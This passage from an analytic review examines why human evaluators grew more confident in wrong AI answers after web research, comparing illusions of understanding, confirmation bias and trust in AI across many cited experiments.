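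The Recchia study tracked evaluators' confidence in the same 12 wrong AI answers throughout, including the confidence of people who ended up rejecting them, so it doesn't compare different sets of wrong answers. Measured this way, the health students' confidence in their wrong answers almost certainly fell, while the evaluators' confidence in the AI's wrong answers rose.

### Searching for false news

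The research on false news mentioned earlier is the closest parallel to the evaluators' rise in confidence. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, ran five experiments in which Americans judged popular recent articles, with and without searching online. An article counted as false or misleading if that was the most common verdict among professional fact-checkers. The table shows, in percentage points, how much searching raised the share of people who rated an article as true.

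| Experiment | Design | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate groups, within two days of publication | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| 2 | Same people before and after searching, within two days | 7.1 | 2.1 (may be chance) |
| 3 | Same as the second, but three to six months later | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| 4 | Same people before and after searching, COVID-19 articles | 6.7 | 3.0 (may be chance) |
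| 5 | Separate groups, with Google search required | 10.7 | 15.0 |

The first four increases for false articles are the rises of 18% to 22% given earlier, expressed in percentage points. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly rated an article as false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it as true changed to "false".

The first and fifth experiments compared people who searched with a separate group who didn't, so judging the same article twice can't alone explain the rise. They are therefore better evidence about the effect of searching than the Recchia study, which had no such group. However, people could also answer that they couldn't tell whether an article was true. Searching may have made some of them more willing to choose an answer, which would raise the share of "true" ratings for all kinds of articles.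 In the second, third and fourth experiments, ratings of false articles also moved towards "true" on a seven-point scale, so willingness to choose is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

### How low-quality results could mislead people

In the fifth experiment, Aslett and colleagues used a browser extension to record people's Google results. They used scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites, to classify sites as reliable or unreliable. Of the people who searched for information about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site in their results, compared with 15% of those who searched for information about a true article.

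Searching raised belief in false articles among people whose results included at least 10% unreliable news sites, but had no detectable effect among those who saw only very reliable sites. This fits the idea of a data void, a topic on which a search engine has little reliable information to show. Publishers of false stories often copy one another, so someone looking for confirmation may find several sites that seem to agree.

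The wording of a search also affected how often it returned unreliable sites. About 9% of searches used the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. For example, one false article claimed that the US faced an "engineered famine". Searches that included the word "engineered" returned unreliable sites 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without it never did. The unusual phrase led people to other sites with the same story.

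The researchers didn't assign people to good or bad results, so this part of the study can't show that bad results caused the false beliefs. People who paste a headline into Google may also be more inclined to believe the article. Aslett and colleagues found that people with lower digital literacy were more likely to search this way.

Publishers have no similar reason to fill the web with pages that support an AI system's mistake about contract law. But an evaluator who searches using the AI's wording could still find misleading support, even on reliable sites. Suppose the AI's answer is that a statement is admissible under one exception to the hearsay rule. If she searches for that exception, she may find several accurate pages that describe it, but none that explain why it doesn't apply to this case. Those pages would support the AI's answer less strongly than they seem to.

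### When searching corrects a false belief

In other experiments, searching made people less likely to believe false claims. Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021), in *Can "Googling" correct misbelief?*, asked Japanese adults to check the claim that Korean residents make up more than 20% of welfare recipients in Japan. The true figure is about 1.7%. Afterwards, 26% of those who had searched for information about the claim believed it, compared with 38% of a control group.

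The control group also searched online, but for information about online shopping, so the difference came from looking into the claim, not just from using a search engine. About half the people invited to each group didn't finish the experiment, but the two groups remained similar in age, education and other measured characteristics.

Searching had its largest effect among people already inclined to accept the false claim, reducing the share who believed it from 50% to 26%. The researchers had expected searching to strengthen the belief in this group. Among people inclined to reject the claim, searching made no detectable difference. Official statistics directly contradicted the claim, which may have made it unusually easy to correct.

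Kessler and Humprecht (2023), in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, also found that searching helped. They showed 106 people in Switzerland a misleading video about COVID-19 vaccines and then let them search the web for as long as they liked. Afterwards, people found the video less credible and had more positive attitudes towards vaccination. While searching, they had rarely opened misleading pages. The study had no comparison group that watched a video without searching, so some of the change may have been the video's effect wearing off.

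Better sources can also raise confidence and accuracy together. In a trial with 59 clinicians, *Speed and Accuracy of a Point of Care Web-Based Knowledge Resource* compared a local medical website with other online sources. The clinicians' odds of giving an accurate answer were about six times as high with the local site. They were also more confident when they used it, but less often confident in a wrong answer. A rise in confidence after research may therefore come with an even larger rise in accuracy, so it isn't a warning sign by itself.

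### Using search to check an AI system's answers

The experiments on AI answers also give mixed results. In *Catch Me if You Search*, 560 people rated the accuracy of AI answers to general questions, some correct and some with minor or major errors. One group had no search results, another saw three fixed results beside each answer, and a third did their own Google searches. Everyone also rated their confidence in their accuracy rating. The table compares the first and third groups, on scales from 1 to 5.

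| AI answer | Accuracy rating, no search | Accuracy rating, own search | Confidence in that rating, no search | Confidence in that rating, own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 | 4.16 | 3.91 | 4.32 |
| Minor error | 3.66 | 3.42 | 3.53 | 3.73 |
| Major error | 3.01 | 2.63 | 3.74 | 3.90 |

People who searched rated correct answers as more accurate and wrong answers as less accurate. In the Recchia study, the opposite happened with wrong answers. Searchers were also slightly more confident in their ratings of wrong answers than the group without search results, but those differences could be due to chance. Higher confidence here doesn't mean more faith in the AI, because someone who is sure that an answer is wrong would also report high confidence.

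Searching worked well partly because about 91% of the search results people found included at least one correct answer. People also didn't have to work out what to look for, because the researchers supplied a search query they could use or change. Even so, searchers rated answers with minor errors 3.42 on average, which is still on the "accurate" side of the scale.

Yazan and colleagues, whose chatbot was wrong half the time, made searching much harder. They wrote most of their questions after studying why chatbots and search engines gave wrong answers. The chatbot's wrong answer to each question was the most common misleading answer in the search results. For example, it said that Asian elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, when the correct answer was bottlenose dolphins. Someone who searched for confirmation could easily find pages that seemed to support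 the mistake.

This may help explain why ordinary web searching didn't predict accuracy in their experiment. Consulting other AI sources did, but mainly when the original chatbot was right, with no clear benefit when it was wrong. Consulting a second AI may often have reassured people about a correct answer without helping them spot a mistake.

Whether participants checked seemed to depend largely on habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary web pages for all six questions, while 63 never did. People may also have opened more pages when they found a question hard, which could hide a benefit of searching.

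Yazan and colleagues asked about confidence only after people had answered. When the chatbot was wrong, more confident people were more likely to answer correctly. Some of them may have been confident because they had found good evidence against the chatbot, which would be a good effect of research.

The two experiments differ in many ways, so we can't be sure that the quality of the search results explains why searching helped in only one of them. As with the Recchia study, it would help to know how well people answer the same questions when they search without seeing the AI's answers. If research raised evaluators' confidence in wrong AI answers even on questions where people searching without the AI usually found the right answer, the cause would more likely be how evaluators search, or how they judge what they find, after seeing the AI's answer.

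## Do the two illusions describe what happened to the evaluators?

The two illusions only partly describe what happened to the evaluators. Their result looks most like the effect of extra information, in which people's confidence rises more than their accuracy as they learn more, and least like the illusion of explanatory depth. Searching the internet, or knowing that experts understand a subject, could have made evaluators feel that they understood law or surgery better, but nobody measured that feeling. The table compares each effect with the evaluators' case.

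| | What people rate | When the rating is too high | What changes it | Is there a true answer to score it against? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory depth | How well they understand how something works | Before they try to explain it | Trying to explain lowers it | Rarely; researchers infer the error from the drop |
| Internet search | How well they could explain or remember things unaided | After a quick search | Searching raises it; a delay, or writing an answer first, weakens the effect | Sometimes, in a later test without the internet |
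| Community of knowledge | How well they understand something new to them | When they learn that experts understand it | Access to the experts' explanation seems to matter | No, but nobody has given them an explanation |
| Extra information | How likely their own prediction or answer is to be right | After more facts than they can use | More facts raise it | Yes |
| The evaluators | How likely the AI's answer is to be right | After web research, when the answer is wrong | Reading the AI's answer and researching it both raise it | Yes |

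Even the effect of extra information only loosely matches the evaluators' case, because the handicappers and football experts were judging their own predictions, while the evaluators were judging an AI's answer. The effect also describes the evaluators' result but does little to explain it. Every other effect in the table could explain the result only if feeling that one understands a subject also leads one to believe a particular claim about it.

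### Effort that exposes ignorance and effort that hides it

The evaluators' confidence moved in the opposite direction from that of people who discover their illusion of explanatory depth. Someone who thinks she understands a zipper tries to explain it, gets stuck and lowers her rating of her own understanding, whereas an evaluator who has little idea how to answer a question about contract law researches it for 20 minutes and ends up more confident.

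This doesn't refute the illusion of explanatory depth, because researching a question is a different kind of effort from explaining something from memory. Someone researching contract law takes in new material, which someone explaining how a zipper works doesn't have.

Even if Recchia and colleagues had asked evaluators about their understanding, a higher rating after research wouldn't necessarily have been an illusion. Suppose an evaluator rated her understanding of hearsay at 2 out of 7 before her research and 4 afterwards. She may well have learned that much. To find out, the researchers would have to ask her to explain the rule and have a specialist mark her explanation. The evaluators' confidence is easier to interpret because each question had a correct answer.

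### The explanation an evaluator never has to produce

A made-up case shows how research could keep a gap in someone's understanding hidden. A hardware wholesaler signs a letter promising to keep an offer of 500 drills open for a month, then withdraws the offer after a week. An AI system answers that the wholesaler may do this because the buyer paid nothing for the promise. That is the general rule in American contract law, and an evaluator who searches for it will find many accurate pages. But the answer is wrong, because American commercial law makes an exception for merchants who promise in a signed document to keep an offer to buy or sell goods open.

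The evaluator hasn't had to explain anything herself. The AI's answer gave her a reason, and the pages filled in details such as what counts as payment. If someone asked her to explain from scratch when a seller may withdraw an offer, she would have to say whether the rule is the same for every seller, and might realise that she doesn't know. But she might also explain the general rule smoothly without ever thinking of merchants, and then explaining wouldn't expose the gap in her knowledge.

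In the first wave of the Recchia study, the researchers paid an extra $100 to evaluators who summarised, in a few sentences per question, how they had arrived at their final probability. In the second wave they made the summary compulsory, and confidence in wrong answers still rose.

But giving reasons for a verdict is different from explaining how a rule works, so the summaries didn't test whether explaining would lower the evaluators' confidence. They resemble the lists of reasons that left political attitudes unchanged in Fernbach and colleagues' research. Many evaluators probably also wrote their summaries after settling on a final probability, too late for the writing to change it. We can't assume that a proper explanation would have lowered their confidence either, because the moderating effect of such explanations on political attitudes hasn't replicated well.

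### What explanations and sources each do

The web pages an evaluator finds are evidence, though often weak, about whether the AI's answer is right. The evaluator's feeling that the law now makes sense is evidence only if it occurs more often with right answers than with wrong ones.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of explanations and sources. They gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, people saw an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. People could open the links but not run their own searches. They then gave their own answer and rated their confidence in it. The table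 shows what happened when Theta was wrong.

| What came with Theta's wrong answer | People who agreed with it | Average confidence in their own answer (1 to 7) | People who wrote a follow-up question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 4.92 | 65% |
| Explanation | 83% | 5.47 | 28% |
| Links | 68% | 5.43 | 47% |
| Explanation and links | 77% | 5.61 | 26% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. When there were no links, people also thought the explanations justified wrong answers about as well as right ones, with average ratings of 5.51 and 5.52 out of 7. So people couldn't judge whether an answer was true by how good its explanation seemed.

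People who received an explanation were also much less likely to want to ask anything further. This fits Keil's suggestion that a feeling of understanding helps people decide when to stop looking. But Kim and colleagues didn't ask participants how well they understood the subject. Participants may have stopped because they trusted the answer, without feeling that they understood the subject.

Links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Without an explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten points. But links also made people more confident when Theta was wrong, even though they opened one only 28% of the time in that condition. The links seem to have worked partly as evidence and partly as reassurance, since several participants wrote that just having sources made an answer more credible.

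The evaluators in the Recchia study read an explanation and then looked for sources, so the closest comparison in Kim and colleagues' study is between an explanation alone and an explanation with links. Adding the links made people a little more confident in their own answers but less likely to accept Theta's wrong ones. Some of that added confidence came from people who had rejected Theta's answer. The evaluators, by contrast, moved further towards the AI's wrong answers. A likely reason is that Kim and colleagues supplied relevant and mostly accurate pages, while the evaluators had to find their own pages on harder subjects.

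About three quarters of people accepted a wrong answer that came with an explanation, even with good sources one click away. The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong unaided, so Theta's mistakes often matched what people would have guessed. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who had opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't, though those who checked may have been more careful to begin with.

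Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, but concluded that Brazil had more than two thirds of the continent's people, when those figures make it about half. People agreed with the self-contradictory explanations 70% of the time, compared with 83% for consistent ones. The size of this difference is uncertain because there were only three self-contradictory explanations. But most people seem to have missed or ignored contradictions that they could have found with simple arithmetic. Having to restate the explanations in their own words might have helped them notice.

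### Feeling that one understands because experts do

Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb's experiments on the community of knowledge best support the analogy. Their participants felt they understood something better without explaining it, researching it or reading any explanation of it. This is closer to the evaluators' situation than the zipper example is, because the evaluators also relied on a source that seemed to understand more than they did.

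In Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016), participants read short descriptions of invented phenomena, such as a glowing rock or a weather system with helium rain. Each description said whether scientists understood the phenomenon. In the first experiment, 69 participants rated their own understanding at an average of 2.42 out of 7 when the description said scientists understood the phenomenon, and 1.79 when it said they didn't.

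A second experiment, with 106 people, added a case in which scientists understood the phenomenon but had to keep their explanation secret for the government. Ratings averaged 1.93 when the explanation was open, 1.77 when it was secret and 1.63 when scientists had none. Sloman and Rabb conclude in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* that the effect occurs only when people seem to have access to the explanation. The averages support this less clearly, since the rating for secret explanations falls about midway between the other two.

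Two more experiments tested whether people were instead rating how understandable the phenomenon was, or mistaking its description for an explanation. Describing the phenomenon as easy or hard to understand didn't change the effect. When the researchers shortened the descriptions and reminded people that a description isn't an explanation, ratings still averaged 2.10 when scientists understood the phenomenon and 1.90 when they didn't. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan's *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture* found the effect in China too.

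The effect seems to require that someone else understands the subject and that their explanation is accessible, and an evaluator has both. The AI system appears to understand the question, and its explanation is on her screen. When she searches the web, she also finds explanations published by specialists who understand the subject. Opening a law professor's page could therefore make her feel that she understands hearsay before she has followed the professor's argument.

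However, the effect was small, ranging from 0.2 to about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. People's ratings stayed near the bottom, and someone who rates her understanding at 2.42 doesn't think she has mastered the subject. The experiments also didn't measure whether people became more confident in a particular claim.

Jones and Haga (2025), in *You Understand, So I Understand*, measured belief as well as understanding. In their second study, 396 people read about a court case in which an expert witness had assessed a defendant's state of mind using an invented technique, "Cognitive Intent Imaging". Some read that the witness understood the science behind the technique and could explain it, but didn't. Others read that the witness couldn't explain it. The table shows the average ratings.

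| What people rated | Witness understood the technique | Witness didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Their own understanding of it (1 to 5) | 2.07 | 1.52 |
| Their belief that it was real (1 to 5) | 2.17 | 1.81 |
| The weight they gave the testimony (0 to 100) | 47 | 32 |

Understanding and belief rose together, as they would have to if an illusion of understanding made the evaluators more confident. But one needn't have caused the other. People have good reason to distrust a witness who can't explain his own method, even if they think they understand it. Likewise, an evaluator has good reason to believe an answer that specialists agree with, whether or not their agreement makes her feel knowledgeable.

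### Does the contrast hold when an AI writes the search results?

Checking an AI system's answer against sources works best when the sources don't share its mistakes. Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the links, so an evaluator may read a second AI explanation before opening a page. If both systems learned from similar text, they may both leave out the exception for merchants. She would then have two fluent explanations that agree, but little more evidence than one gives her. The Recchia study doesn't cover this case, because the evaluators had instructions not to use generative AI.

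Research on AI search suggests that the problem is real. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length. Some people used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that answered their queries in prose. The last pair included a Toyota 4Runner, and the tool tended to report its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

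People using the AI tool worked faster and, when it was right, chose about as well as those using ordinary search. When it was wrong, they relied on it too much. In a second experiment, the researchers used colours to highlight information that might be wrong, and people noticed more errors and made better choices.

Spatharioti and colleagues ran these experiments in spring 2023. AI search tools have improved greatly since then, but the errors people made are still informative. Participants accepted a wrong number for a car's cargo space, and a person can do that just by trusting the tool, without feeling that she understands cars.

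Trust also mattered in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), which compared search results with and without AI summaries that stressed the benefits or harms of an issue. Summaries stressing benefits had a clear effect on attitudes only among people whose general trust in AI was above a certain level. If the summaries had persuaded people by making them feel they understood the issue, they should have had some effect on less trusting readers too. The pattern looks more like deference to the AI, though people who distrust AI may also have read the summaries less closely.

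A summary could affect an evaluator's research before she judges the answer. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) tests whether AI summaries make people more confident about which search results to explore further. An evaluator with that confidence might open fewer pages and miss the one that mentions merchants. The same paper cites a finding that Google's AI summaries didn't reduce people's mental workload. That finding counts somewhat against the idea that AI summaries inflate people's sense of their own knowledge by making searches easy.

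In the large experiments comparing AI-written summaries with web search, people who read the summaries reported shallower knowledge. Participants in the SUV experiments relied too much on AI answers. The people and tasks differed, but the results suggest that people can depend heavily on an AI-written explanation without feeling especially knowledgeable. An AI summary may therefore weaken the protection that sources offer even if it creates no illusion of understanding.

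### Explanatory depth in writing about AI

Some writers on AI refer to the illusion of explanatory depth without testing whether it occurs when people read AI answers. For example, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists it and confirmation bias among the biases that make AI systems' false statements more dangerous.

Shiffrin and colleagues predict that illusions of deeper understanding will increase as search engines and AI systems make information easier to get. They suggest that overrating the source could add to the illusion, though someone could overrate a source and still be realistic about her own understanding.

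Education researchers have stretched the term in a similar way. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* uses it for learners who watch an explanation and then overestimate how much they understood. Rozenblit and Keil found their illusion in people who hadn't yet received any explanation. Both mistakes may be common, but a drop in people's ratings of their own understanding after they try to explain a zipper is poor evidence about what happens when they read a polished answer.

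### What the illusions predict

If a false sense of understanding made the evaluators more confident, their self-rated understanding should have risen along with their confidence. Researchers could check this by also asking, at each of the three ratings, a question such as "How well could you explain this area of law?" If confidence in wrong answers rose while self-rated understanding stayed level, a growing sense of understanding couldn't explain the rise.

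If both rose, the result would be harder to interpret, because a good web page gives an evaluator evidence and also teaches her something. More specific predictions from each effect could help. If searching itself inflates people's sense of knowledge, as Fisher and colleagues argue, then 20 minutes of research on contract law should also raise an evaluator's rating of how well she could explain surgery. If the community of knowledge is responsible, her rating of her own understanding should rise as soon as she learns that legal specialists agree, and rise less if their reasons are behind a paywall. If the effect of extra information is responsible, her confidence should keep rising as she reads more pages, even if the later ones add little. That effect leads to no prediction about her understanding.

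A stronger test would change evaluators' sense of understanding and check whether their confidence changes too. After their research, a randomly chosen group would put away the AI's answer and the web pages, then write a step-by-step explanation of how the legal rule works and when it doesn't apply. They would then rate their understanding and their confidence. If research had given them a false sense of understanding, and their confidence depended on it, both ratings should be lower than those of evaluators who didn't have to explain the rule. If only their rating of understanding were lower, the illusion would be real but wouldn't explain their confidence.

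Evaluators would have to explain how the rule works, because explaining why the AI's answer is right might raise their confidence. The test would also need two comparison groups, one that copies out a text and one that explains something unrelated, such as a zipper, because *Broad effects of shallow understanding* found that ratings can fall after either task. If explaining a zipper reduced confidence in a legal answer as much as explaining the rule did, the evaluators would have become humbler in general and might not have found a gap in their knowledge of the law.

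Lower confidence wouldn't necessarily make the evaluators better at catching mistakes. By the rough estimates given earlier, they finished 88% confident in right answers and 78% confident in wrong ones. Suppose explaining lowered both by 0.7 in log odds, to about 78% and 64%. Their average confidence would be about 75%, which matches how often the AI was right, but they would still lean towards its wrong answers. To catch more errors, they would need to lose more confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. That could happen if the evaluator in the drill case, while trying to explain when a seller may withdraw an offer, stopped to check whether merchants follow a different rule.

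## Do confirmation bias and trust in the AI explain it better?

Confirmation bias and trust in the AI explain why research moved evaluators towards the AI's answer in particular, which the two illusions do not explain. Someone who merely feels more knowledgeable about contract law could become surer of either option. But most of the evidence for both explanations comes from other experiments, because the Recchia study didn't test them separately.

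Recchia and colleagues describe confirmation bias as the tendency to search for, interpret, favour and recall information that fits what one already believes. This covers several mistakes, and an evaluator can make any one of them without the others. She may type a query that assumes the AI is right, interpret the results in the AI's favour, or treat support for one part of the answer as support for its conclusion.

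### Queries that assume the answer

People's search terms can reflect what they already believe. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 people. In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs about six topics, including caffeine and nuclear energy, and then wrote a search term for each. People who thought caffeine was healthy were more likely to search for its benefits. The correlations between belief and search term were small (0.13 to 0.24), and on every topic about two thirds or more of the terms didn't favor either side.

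When a query does favor one side, it can change what people believe. The researchers randomly assigned people to search Google for phrases such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people's opinions afterwards differed in the direction of their query, by 0.29 to 1.39 standard deviations. The search results seem to have caused this, because opinions didn't detectably differ among another 251 people who saw identical results but believed that they came from different queries.

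People can search this way without meaning to confirm anything. When participants chose a food whose health effects they were unsure about, only 8% said they wrote their search term to confirm what they believed. Excluding them hardly weakened the link between belief and search term.

An evaluator may have no opinion about contract law, but the AI's answer gives her one to base her search on. In the made-up drill case, a search for "withdraw offer buyer paid nothing" would mostly turn up the general rule that the AI relied on, while a search for "when must a seller keep an offer open" would be more likely to turn up the exception for merchants.

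Leung and Urminsky warn that their effect may not appear when a prominent cue leads everyone to the same search, whatever they believe. An AI's answer is such a cue. An evaluator who doubts the answer might still copy its wording into her queries, which could make them narrow even if she isn't biased.

We don't know how narrow the evaluators' queries were. One published recording shows someone searching for both Lojban verbs together, which favours neither option, but that person was probably one of the two most accurate participants, neither of whom saw the AI's answer. The researchers have the other recordings and could classify the queries in them.

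Narrow queries also can't raise average confidence in wrong answers unless evaluators overlook how narrow the queries are. An evaluator who realises that her query would turn up supporting pages whether or not the AI is right will give those pages little weight. A small study of 130 people by Leung and Urminsky suggests that people do overlook the narrowness. The researchers asked half the participants to do a second search, which gave them a chance to notice what the first had left out. Their final beliefs were still at least as closely correlated with their original ones as those of participants who searched only once (0.73 against 0.58, a difference that could be chance).

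### Reading in the answer's favour

Even an evaluator who finds the right page can misread it. Suppose she finds the exception for merchants, which applies to promises in a signed document. If she already thinks the AI is right, she may decide that an ordinary business letter doesn't count.

This kind of reading can raise confidence even when the evidence is balanced. Suppose an evaluator is 75% confident in an answer and finds four independent pages, two supporting it and two opposing it, each of which should shift the odds by a factor of three. She would stay at 75% if she weighed all four fairly, but would rise to 90% if she gave the opposing pages half their proper weight in log odds.

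The best-known evidence for biased reading concerns political beliefs. Leung and Urminsky describe a 1979 experiment in which people saw mixed evidence about capital punishment. They mostly acknowledged the evidence that supported their existing view and ignored or dismissed the rest.

Leung and Urminsky's results suggest that the problem is milder for less charged topics. In one study, 770 people used a custom search engine to find out how thinking abilities change with age. Some saw results for their own search terms, while others saw a mixture of positive and negative results. Those who saw the mixture ended up with a more positive view (3.88 against 3.28), so they took in evidence that their own searches had missed.

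In another study, 751 people reported their beliefs about caffeine before and after a search. Their earlier beliefs predicted their later ones almost as strongly when everyone used the same neutral query (regression coefficient 0.55) as when people used their own (0.64). So narrow queries explained only a small part of why beliefs persisted. Biased reading could explain some of the rest, but so could good judgment, since someone who already knows a fair amount about caffeine shouldn't abandon her view after one search.

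Evaluators had no personal stake in whether a Lojban sentence used *klaku* or *krixa*, so they had less reason to read defensively than people with strong views on capital punishment. But their material was harder to interpret. A layperson often can't tell whether the facts of a case satisfy a legal condition, and the AI has already told her that they do. Nobody has measured how evaluators read the pages they found, so the argument that they read with bias in the Recchia study rests on analogy.

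### Treating support for a part as support for the whole

Recchia and colleagues suspect that evaluators made a more specific mistake, becoming more confident in the AI's conclusion when they found support for any of its claims.

Checking the parts of an answer can be sensible. Suppose a right answer contains five true claims, and a wrong answer contains four true claims and one false one. An evaluator who is 75% confident checks four claims at random and finds them all true. This would always happen with a right answer, but only one time in five with a wrong one, so her confidence should rise to 94%.

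Evaluators don't pick claims at random, though. They can easily check what a Lojban word means or what a legal rule says in general. They have more trouble checking whether the rule applies to the case in front of them, and that may well be where the mistake is. If the false claim is always the one the evaluator can't check, she will confirm the other four whether the answer is right or wrong, so her confidence should stay at 75%. If she reasons as though she had picked the claims at random, her confidence rises to 94% for right and wrong answers alike.

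The researchers tried automating this kind of checking. A program split an AI's answer into separate facts and checked each one with a web search, and the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the results to reach a verdict. This method was no more accurate than simply asking a model the question. The program may have failed for other reasons, but the result fits the idea that checking individual facts can miss the important mistake.

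Even an evaluator with no prior belief that the AI is right could make this mistake, by confirming four easy claims and giving them too much weight. She would be biased towards the AI only because she was checking its claims and not those of someone arguing for the other option.

### Does seeing both sides help?

If evaluators lean towards the AI because they consider only its side, showing them the other side should help. Before the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. They could discuss the questions with gpt-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model than the one in the main experiment, but could not search the web. When the researchers had asked the model directly, it answered three of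 each person's four questions correctly.

Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each possible answer. The table compares the groups after they talked to the model.

| | Saw arguments for both answers | Didn't see them |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73% | 69% |
| Average move towards the model's answer, in log odds | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.376 | 0.329 |

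The difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance. But when the model was wrong, people who had seen both arguments were clearly more accurate (p < 0.001), and the researchers found no matching drop in accuracy when it was right. If accuracy on the right answers was unchanged, the four-point overall difference implies a gain of about 16 points on the wrong ones.

The researchers hadn't planned this comparison. They note that Kenton and colleagues found something similar in 2024 with language models as judges. Hearing both sides made those judges more accurate when the AI was wrong but less accurate when it was right.

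People who saw both arguments were more accurate on wrong answers but had a worse Brier score. A Brier score squares the gap between the probability someone states and the truth, so it penalises doubt about right answers as well as confidence in wrong ones. People who hadn't seen both arguments trusted the model more, which helped them on three questions out of four. Recchia and colleagues explain the result this way and warn that it may not hold where the AI is wrong more often. The arguments therefore seem to have made people more doubtful in general, which hurt their scores on right answers more than it helped on wrong ones.

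Participants generally found it hard to catch the model's mistakes by talking to it. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had originally been wrong. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, participants got it to contradict itself or worked out the answer from its responses. The rest were mostly slips and lucky guesses.

Older research supports showing both sides. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, leading people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. A developer who only asks evaluators to be objective may therefore achieve little.

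Considering the opposite doesn't always remove the bias. Leung and Urminsky assigned people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Without being asked to consider the opposite, the two groups ended up with beliefs 1.67 points apart. Asking people before the search how the opposite query might have changed their beliefs reduced the gap to 0.87 points.

Participants in the preliminary experiment may have moved less towards the model's answer because they trusted the model less, without thinking any harder about the alternative. The instructions pointed out that at least one of the two arguments must have a problem, since only one answer could be right. Participants therefore saw the model argue for something false, perhaps quite convincingly.

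### Trusting the AI when the evidence is too hard

Deferring to an AI can raise people's confidence even when they have very little evidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the AI model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong.

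In one experiment, people withheld an answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could ask the AI. Across the groups with no money at stake, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%. Only the third experiment, with 812 people, also measured confidence. The table shows its results, with confidence on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Answer withheld | Correct | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
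| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 30 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 76 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 38 |
| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 74 |

When participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, they asked the AI slightly less often and overruled it more. They were still about twice as confident as people without the AI.

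The rise in confidence doesn't come only from people giving answers they would otherwise have withheld. Even if everyone who withheld an answer had reported zero confidence, the remaining answers in the group that had no AI and no money at stake would have averaged only about 36.

In most people's experience, AI systems answer simple factual questions correctly, so trusting the AI may have been a reasonable policy that failed on unusual questions. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI can't have been sensible delegation because it was nearly always wrong, but participants had little way of knowing that. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether an AI that is usually right, as it was in the Recchia study, reduces "I don't know" answers as much.

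The experiments are still useful here because participants became more confident without a web search or a long explanation. The researchers had asked the AI for brief answers. Participants may have felt more knowledgeable, which nobody measured, but a simpler explanation is that they believed the AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues compare their results with Shaw and Nave's work on "cognitive surrender", in which people who consulted an AI set up to make mistakes became less accurate and more confident. Neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, participants accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time.

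Deferring can work well for someone who knows when to do it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed conversations from Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, in which people with an AI's help had done better than either people or the AI alone. On questions of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many simply answered when they knew the answer and accepted the AI's when they didn't. The longer conversations may also just reflect harder questions. But deferring selectively helps only people who know things the AI doesn't, and few evaluators in the Recchia study knew any law, surgery or Lojban.

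### Why would deference raise confidence after the search?

Trust in the AI easily explains why evaluators were confident, but not why their confidence rose after they searched. If an evaluator trusts an AI because it is usually right, her confidence should rise as soon as she reads its answer, and twenty minutes of searching shouldn't change it. Trust that built up over the 48 questions wouldn't explain the rise either, since it would have raised her ratings both before and after each search.

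She may simply have held back until the research was over. Or the research may have made her rely less on her own judgment. Before searching, she might give some weight to her hunch and expect to work out the answer. If she then reads several pages about hearsay and can't follow them, she may drop the hunch and rely on the AI's record instead. Recchia and colleagues quote one evaluator who reasoned in much this way.

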